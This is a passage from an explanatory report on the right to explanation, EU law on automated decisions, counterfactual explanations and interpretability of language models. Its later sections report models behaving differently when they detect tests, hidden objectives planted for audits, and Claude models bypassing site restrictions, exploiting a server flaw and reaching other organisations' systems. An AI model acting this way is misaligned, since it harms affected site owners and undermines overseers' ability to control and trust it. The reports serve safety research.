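Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which explanations make possible. It includes telling decision-makers about one's interests, planning around their rules, and holding them to account for mistakes and unfairness. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the model's scores. Bax asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

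Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and not impose too great a burden. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is important enough when people are subject to hierarchical institutions they can't realistically avoid. The argument applies equally to a human bureaucracy with secret rules.

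To contest a decision, she thinks, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know the rule and what generally brings about the result it rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay. Explanations of this kind are not much like a list of SHAP scores. She does not ask for a detailed account of how a model processed one person's file, since most people couldn't use one and tailoring it to each person would cost too much. She wants institutions to describe their rules in general terms and to provide free experts who can help, as welfare caseworkers do. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document was missing.

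One objection is that people sometimes need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, took a personality test for each, and got none of them. No employer explained why, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had a case. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer used it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy is doubtful. This is a good reply, but it supports free legal help at least as strongly as it supports explanations.

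Vredenburgh is more optimistic about the technology than the evidence on post-hoc methods warrants. She describes explanations of complex algorithms as "possible and cheap", but a simple description of an opaque model may be wrong about the case in question. She accepts that the right to explanation sometimes rules out opaque procedures, when the stakes are high and people can't find out how to comply with the rules. This position is close to Rudin's case for readable models. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that prevailing methods often can't help people plan, reveal the actual reasons behind a decision or support judgements of blame.

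Scholars also disagree about which reasons people need. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen think an effective explanation should supply motivating reasons, the ones that moved the decision-maker, and that post-hoc methods supply at most reasons that would justify the decision. Vredenburgh thinks people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing its motivating reasons. The answer seems to depend on the complaint. A claimant who thinks an agency misapplied its rule can check her file against the rule, but if she suspects the rule was a pretext, she needs to know what actually produced the decision.

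### Explicability as a support for other principles

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets of AI principles, containing 47 principles. Most of these fitted the four principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). They argue that explicability makes the other four possible. For example, people have to understand what good or harm a system does before they can make it beneficial, and justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable.

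Explicability, the fifth principle, can do all this partly because it covers more than knowing how a model works. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the harm that the health algorithm was doing without an account of how it computed its scores. Responsibility for a lender's model depends on contracts and law, so whether the model has a clearly identified owner does not depend on whether it is readable. Explicability also only makes it possible to follow the other principles and does not guarantee that anyone will.

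### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is a difficult case for the view that decisions need explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it relieved pain. They also have evidence that lithium stabilises mood, but how it does so is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

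On this view, hospitals should test a model on the exact task they want it for, compare it with the alternatives on outcomes that matter to patients, and use it only for that task. If a readable model misses more diagnoses than an opaque one, choosing it for its readability harms patients. Some authors have therefore called prioritizing interpretability a "lethal prejudice".

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that preferring the most accurate black box could lead to avoidable deaths, just as preferring an interpretable model could, because a model's benefits depend on how doctors and patients use its outputs. Suppose doctors alone are right in 85% of cases, an opaque model in 95% and a readable model in 92%. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of cases and the readable one in 90%, they will be right about 90% of the time with the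 first and 91% with the second. Whether doctors would behave this way is an open question. In the apartment experiments, people followed clear models no more closely than black boxes.

The comparison with drugs shows that a decision can be justified without an account of the mechanism, but not that patients can do without reasons. If a patient asks why her doctor prescribed lithium, a good answer is that trials found it helps people with her condition. That answer is close to the rule and supporting reasons that Vredenburgh wants.

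The comparison is weaker outside medicine. Doctors and patients usually want the same result, but lenders and applicants often don't. If a lender has mistakenly put someone else's debts in an applicant's file, learning that the model predicts defaults well on average does not help her.

### Meeting the aims in other ways

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that there is a "black box problem" at all. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Treating a lack of interpretability as the problem makes them overlook other solutions. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the article, Krishnan also distinguishes what causes an output from what justifies it. Someone who asks a person for the reasons behind an answer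 wants a justification, not an account of which neurons fired.

Krishnan seems to be right about discrimination, because audits of outcomes can detect it without any explanation of the model. Contesting a single decision looks harder, since a comparison of group averages can't show whether the lender made a mistake about one applicant. But the lender could offer anyone it refuses a fresh decision by a loan officer who doesn't see the score and who gives reasons. The applicant would then have reasons for the decision that counted, even though the model stayed opaque.

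This would be expensive, and applicants would have to decide whether to appeal without knowing why they were refused. Explaining the first decision will often be the cheapest way to help them, though not the only way. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further and argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Someone could accept this and still think that a lender should explain its refusals, because a policy can be good even if no one has a right to it.

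### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of online credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

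Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding in the way the articles are. Lawyers therefore disputed whether the right existed, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed anything more was a trade secret.

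An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the new court thought she should receive the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert added a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

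The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If that court confirmed that the score the agency had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

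The Court reasoned that people need this information mainly to put their case and contest the decision. This reasoning is closer to Vredenburgh's argument than to the view that explanation matters for its own sake. The words "actually applied" could also be a problem for a company that relies on a post-hoc imitation of its model to explain its decisions. The judgment does not discuss such methods, but an imitation that uses different variables would not describe the procedure the company applied.

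An Austrian law generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law precludes this. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. CK may therefore have to rely on a judge's review of a formula she has not seen.

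The GDPR's rules leave a large gap because they apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. But if staff genuinely weigh a score against other evidence, as Amsterdam intended with Smart Check, the organisation may not have to give the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions.

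### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person asking, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

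It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Under *Article 113*, as amended, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with some exceptions. Article 86 is not an exception, but the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are. For uses like credit scoring, these provisions start only on 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Article 86 is already in force on paper, but a lender could argue that its model is not yet legally high-risk. An applicant refused credit in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

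### Counterfactual explanations

When the Court suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, it was describing something close to a counterfactual explanation. This states the nearest change in a person's inputs that would have altered the outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2018 as a way to give people useful information under the GDPR. In symbols, the software looks for

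x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approved

where x is the person's actual inputs, x′ is an altered version, f is the model's decision and d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. A common choice is

d(x, x′) = Σ |x′i − xi| / si

where si is the typical spread of input i among applicants. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to compare a change in euros with a change in years.

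Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 100 on this formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years in current job

An applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 80 − 30 + 20 = 70, so the lender refuses her. She could have made up the missing 30 points in any of these ways.

| Input | Actual value | Value needed | Typical spread | Distance |
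|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €55,000 | €20,000 | 0.75 |
| Debt | €10,000 | €0 | €8,000 | 1.25 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 |

No combination of changes is smaller than the change in the last row, so the lender tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had been in her job for five years.

She can understand this statement without knowing the formula, and the lender can give it without revealing the weights. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once on the changed inputs, which isn't true of a SHAP score. If she has worked there for six years, she will see at once that the lender has the wrong data.

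The answer depends on how the lender measures distance. If it had used a spread of three years for time in a job, that distance would have been 1.0, and the lender would have told her to earn more instead. She would not know that the lender had made this choice, or that it could have picked whichever answer suited it.

### When the nearest change is no help

The applicant can't go back and start her job three years earlier. If the model had used her age or a past bankruptcy, there might have been nothing she could do at all. Developers can restrict the search to changes that are open to her, a set A(x), and replace distance with the effort c that each change would take:

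x* = argmin c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approved and x′ in A(x)

It is better to ask which changes the applicant can make, but the lender rarely knows the answer. Earning an extra €15,000 a year may be easy for someone whose employer has just offered her a promotion and impossible for someone who looks after a sick parent. For some people, A(x) contains no change that would lead to approval.

Inputs also affect one another. Suppose the lender tells her that an income of €55,000 would have been enough, and she changes employers to earn it. Her time in the job falls to zero and her score is 110 − 30 + 0 = 80, so the lender refuses her again. In the new job, she would need €65,000. The original statement was true of the model but bad advice. If she had stayed another year and repaid about €6,700, she would have qualified. A caseworker could have worked that out, but the search for the nearest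 change did not cover that option.

The lender may also change the model or the threshold while she is acting on the explanation. If she stays in her job and clears her debts within a year, her score rises to 80 − 0 + 30 = 110. But if the lender has since raised the threshold to 120, or retrained the model with different weights, she has spent a year meeting a standard that no longer applies. A lender could promise to honour its explanations for a fixed period, but it would then bear the risk that conditions worsen, so it has little reason to do this unless required to.

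Some changes raise a score without making the applicant any more likely to repay. For example, she would gain 30 points by moving her debts into her partner's name. Vredenburgh prefers to tell people what generally helps borrowers repay, partly because this gives them less reason to game the system.

A correct explanation may describe an unjust rule. The clinic that selected patients by the cost of their care could tell the group B patient that it would have admitted her if her care had cost 500 more. This counterfactual explanation is correct, but to act on it she would have to run up medical bills. A lender that counts an eastern district against applicants could advise them to move west. In both cases the person would have to adapt to a rule that the institution should change.

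### What recourse needs besides information

Recourse is a practical way to get a different decision. Vredenburgh accepts that if the state denies someone benefits, an explanation can't help them overturn the denial unless there is an appeals process. She adds that an appeals process doesn't help people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

An appeal also has to be decided in time to help. CK waited more than five years after her first victory in court for the ruling from Luxembourg, and the Austrian court then had to apply it. A tenant who wants a particular flat needs an answer within days, before the landlord lets it. Someone appealing against the loss of a benefit may need the payments to continue until the appeal is over. People also need time to gather evidence, such as the payslips they were asked for under Robodebt.

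An independent reviewer has to hear the appeal. If the reviewer only reruns the model, the result will be the same unless the data have changed. A useful reviewer can consider evidence the model never received, such as a letter confirming a promotion, and can inspect the formula and records even when the company calls them secret. The reviewer should probably also form a view of the case before seeing the score, because people readily follow a model's mistakes.

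The reviewer then needs the power to correct what went wrong. Reversing one refusal may not be enough. If a credit agency reported incorrect debt information, it will send the same error to the next lender unless someone makes it change its records. When the rule is at fault, individual appeals leave most of the harm uncorrected. If a bad rule leads a lender to wrongly refuse 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal and 60% of those succeed, appeals will help 30 people and leave 970 wrongly refused.

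The US transplant network handled this better by requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost because of the old kidney equation. The patients did not have to understand the equation or file an appeal.

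## Inspecting the internals of large language models

A lender's model makes one kind of decision, so it makes sense for an applicant to ask for an explanation of a single result. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, do many kinds of task, including writing software, answering medical questions and filling in forms on websites. Their developers can't test every situation in advance, and knowing why a model wrote one sentence would help them only a little to predict how it will behave with a different user.

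Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the concepts a model represents internally and the steps it carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field by the explanations it produces, which are about the model, identify causes and are falsifiable. LIME and SHAP instead score the inputs to a single prediction without examining the model's internals.

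### Features and circuits

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, and a circuit is a group of features that trigger one another. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a circuit that is active when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to trigger "Austin".

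To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation h as a sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₙdₙ

Each activation can be described as a combination of fixed patterns, called features, from a learned dictionary. Each feature has a strength in that activation, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features describe each activation. A person or another AI model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and names it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found about 3% of them at most.

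The names researchers give features are guesses. To test them, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature and check whether the output changes as expected. When Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. If suppressing a "Texas" feature left the answer "Austin" unchanged, the proposed circuit connecting them would be wrong or incomplete. An intervention is better evidence than a heat map because it tests a cause, but success on one prompt doesn't show that the feature has the same effect on others.

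### Reading individual neurons

Each neuron in a large language model computes a number, multiplies a fixed pattern by it, and adds the result to the model's activation. Neurons would be the simplest parts to study, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

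Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in an open model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, and adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

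They read these contributions with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which is still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text corrupted the lens's readings, and they describe a new version that mostly discards the noisiest positions.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, extends the argument to a language model. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of that model raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%.

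That result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same loss fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or part of a word rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron in a large model is easy to understand, there are many more of them to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

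Neurons are already useful for some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test that only asked the models questions could have missed this, because a model fails such a test whether the knowledge is gone or hidden.

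### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the words alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report success as:

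share of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many texts. A perfect description would score 1, and one that allowed no better guess of the activation than h̄ would score 0. The descriptions score 0.6 to 0.8, so they leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

Researchers tested text descriptions of a model's activations by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the second line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the change back into numbers and added it to the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

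The training does not reward a description for being true. Some descriptions of a text about a historical dynasty name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other means. A hurried auditor might not do this, and people rely too much on fluent written explanations.

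### Where inspection comes in the pipeline

The developer of a language model first chooses the pretraining text, from which the model learns to predict words, and then the rewards for further training. Inspection mostly happens after this training, before the developer or a customer gives the model tools, permissions and users. Inspection can reveal earlier choices that left a trace in the model.

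Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in four other languages, and the target language appeared internally well before the model used it. This led Anthropic to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original languages.

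As with the asthma rule, interpretability helped developers find a fault in the data. The replies were visibly in the wrong language, but finding out why would have been much harder without inspecting the model's internals. Anthropic could not have learned from the descriptions what access a future customer would give the model.

### A model with a planted flaw

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Amodei's essay describes an exercise of this kind, in which a "red team" planted a flaw and several "blue teams" looked for it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is good evidence that the tools can help auditors, but weaker evidence that they are necessary.

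Methods that use only a model's text can also be powerful. One is to write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. A reader commenting on Neel Nanda's essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) mentions the success of this method in audit research, but doubts that it would carry over to commercial models. Companies train these models heavily to sound friendly, so their text may reveal less than a laboratory model's, and their internals may be comparatively more informative.

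Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model from Marks and colleagues to AI agents acting as auditors. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause of its problem more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data that had caused it. This could help outside auditors, who rarely see a company's training data, but they would still need access to the model's activations, which a company can also refuse.

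An audit is easier to score when the organisers have planted the flaw, because they know the right answer. An auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether it has any flaws, or how many.

### Inspection before release

Developers publish a system card describing the tests they ran on each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, a check for signs that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

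A model may behave well in an assessment because its input looks like a test. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with being tested. The subtraction may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate, but the increase is a good reason not to trust the 0% score. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that this simple intervention was more effective than complex methods.

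Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also found internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output did not mention one. Nobody can check such a reading directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these signs more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. In training transcripts of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, they found unwritten reasoning about how the model's work would be graded.

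*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It is easy to read too much into these names, since a model that can summarise a spy novel presumably needs some way to represent manipulation. The important facts are when a feature is active and what it causes.

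The card's figures on reckless behaviour came from watching what the model did. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports destructive behaviour in 18% to 25% of cases in one coding test, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Anthropic warned early users about deploying the model without monitoring, and this advice does not depend on identifying any particular internal feature.

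In these cases, inspection helped Anthropic find the source of a fault and correct a misleading test score. It didn't replace the behavioural tests.

### The case for urgency

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Developers can't rule out behaviour they don't understand, and a deceptive model's answer about whether it is deceptive is poor evidence. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models, which would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He expected the field to develop such a tool within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

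He therefore wanted companies to put more effort into interpretability and governments to make them disclose how they use it. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly to gain time. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Amodei says that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would still be a gap between that knowledge and its practical use. The same is true in his medical comparison, where a doctor who finds a disease on a scan still has to prescribe a treatment.

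### Nanda's more modest case

Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, used to believe that it was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he replies that behavioural tests may fall short of this standard of reliability, but interpretability does too. Its tools introduce errors, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, since someone who understood 99% of the model could still have missed that circuit.

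Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and inspection misses 50%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss 10%. If every deceptive model that passes the behavioural tests also passes inspection, the two together still miss 20%, so inspection adds nothing. Inspection is therefore most valuable when it fails in different cases from the other tests. Even missing only 10% means catching 90%, far below the 99.9% reliability that Nanda tentatively suggests as a definition of "highly reliable".

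One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be deceptive. The reply was that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda is unsure how far his pessimism extends, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that humans have not.

Another commenter mostly agreed with Nanda but questioned one of his preferred alternatives, monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The commenter's concern was that future models might reason in ways that people can't read. Later evidence supports this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI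 found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Inspecting a model's internals becomes more valuable as its written reasoning becomes less informative, even if inspection is no more reliable than Nanda thought.

### Against reverse-engineering

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level of detail. They note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. A large model occupies terabytes, so a description short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out most of it, including the unusual cases where danger often arises.

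Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model performed one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns across many neurons. Developers can then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

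Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about compression is a strong argument against hoping to understand a whole model. It is weaker against narrower work, since Anthropic traced the Russian replies to their source without a complete account of Opus 4.6. That case and the unlearning results also make "roughly nonexistent" out of date. But the Sonnet 4.5 result supports their alternative, because the researchers subtracted one broad pattern without having to trace a circuit. They also want to look inside models, so they disagree with Amodei mainly about the level of detail.

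The two best-known company teams have since become less ambitious about reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that the DeepMind team had moved to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. The review *Balancing rigor and utility* broadly approves, but objects that the team has no way to notice when success on a stand-in task stops tracking safety. Hospitals had the same problem when they used cost as a stand-in for need. In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding a model's mechanisms to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Cammarata's results may revive the ambition to reverse-engineer models, though the growing number of neurons in use suggests this will remain a large job.

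### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude should not have taken on the internet. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

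*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that one response was to cut live web access for internal evaluations. In the terms of the argument at the start, this changed C and left M, the model, as it was. A model that would have submitted the form before the change would still submit it if someone restored access, but without access the test cannot reach a real website. Anthropic could therefore protect the owners of those websites before anyone knew why Claude had acted as it did.

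The measure covers only evaluations, but some of the incidents came from internal use, and customers may connect the same model to the web. Cutting access could also make tests less realistic, and so less informative about how Claude behaves online.

More serious incidents also depended on the setting in which a model was running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Complete knowledge of Claude's circuits would not have revealed that error. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first scan. It found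 no others as severe.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Access can't be the whole explanation, because the model also had it in the other 34 runs. Anthropic's interpretability team has worked on investigations of such incidents, which Lindsey says often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

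Anthropic has also built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the cut in web access, this limits what Claude can do without making it less likely to try. Anthropic would have to change Claude's training to make it less likely to try, and inspecting Claude's internals might help Anthropic work out which part of the training to change.

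## Assessing explanation methods across the whole pipeline

Obermeyer and colleagues needed health records to show that cost was a poor measure of need. Anthropic had to know how its tests were configured before it could tell that Claude was on the real internet. No single profession is likely to find both kinds of fault. Johnson and colleagues asked researchers to consider the whole pipeline in an interdisciplinary setting, but they wrote only one paragraph about this and did not say how to do it.

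At each stage, assessors have to determine what could go wrong, who is competent to judge it, what evidence would settle it, and how much an explanation of the model adds to that evidence. A method that is very useful to developers looking for bugs can be useless to a clinic deciding whether to buy the model.

### Eight aims and eight stages

In their paper on the AI life cycle, Deck and colleagues divide the pipeline into eight stages: formulating the problem, collecting data, analysing data, selecting inputs, building the model, evaluating it, deploying it and using it. They also list eight things people mean by fairness, and match each to the stages where somebody can act on it. Their example is COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use.

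| Aim | Stage | Information that could have helped with COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness understanding: deciding which kind of fairness to pursue | Formulating the problem | How closely age and past offences, the best predictors, correlate with race |
| Data fairness | Collecting and analysing data, selecting inputs | Whether heavier policing led to more arrests of Black people for minor offences |
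| Formal fairness: meeting a statistical standard | Building and evaluating the model | Error rates by race, on more than one measure |
| Perceived fairness | Evaluation, deployment and use | Reactions of a varied focus group to outcomes and explanations |
| Fairness with human oversight | Use | Guidance for judges on what drives a score and how uncertain it is |
| Empowering fairness: letting people contest or change a result | Use | What raised a particular defendant's score |
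| Long-term fairness | Use and later versions | Changes in error rates and in defendants' behaviour |
| Informational fairness: honesty about all of the above | Every stage | Why the company chose its measure of fairness |

The row on formal fairness covers the well-known dispute over COMPAS. Northpointe, its developer, had tested it for predictive parity, which requires flagged people in each group to be equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica compared false positives and false negatives instead, and found that Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. Both findings can be true when base rates differ, as in Amsterdam. Deck and colleagues describe predictive parity as equal error rates, which is closer to what ProPublica tested. Northpointe could not have learned which measure to choose from an explanation of how COMPAS computes its scores.

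Most entries in the last column are not explanations of a model in the usual sense. Deck and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense of explainable AI, which covers only a model's inner workings, from a broad one, which covers any information that helps people understand some aspect of the system. The broad sense includes outcome statistics and even the name of someone to contact about a complaint. Explanation in the broad sense can contribute to all eight aims, but installing SHAP alone does little for most of them.

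The mapping has other limits. It covers only fairness, and its inventors are unsure whether privacy belongs in it. They warn against treating explanations as proof of fairness and say their COMPAS example assumes a company that sincerely wants to be fair.

### Assurance cases

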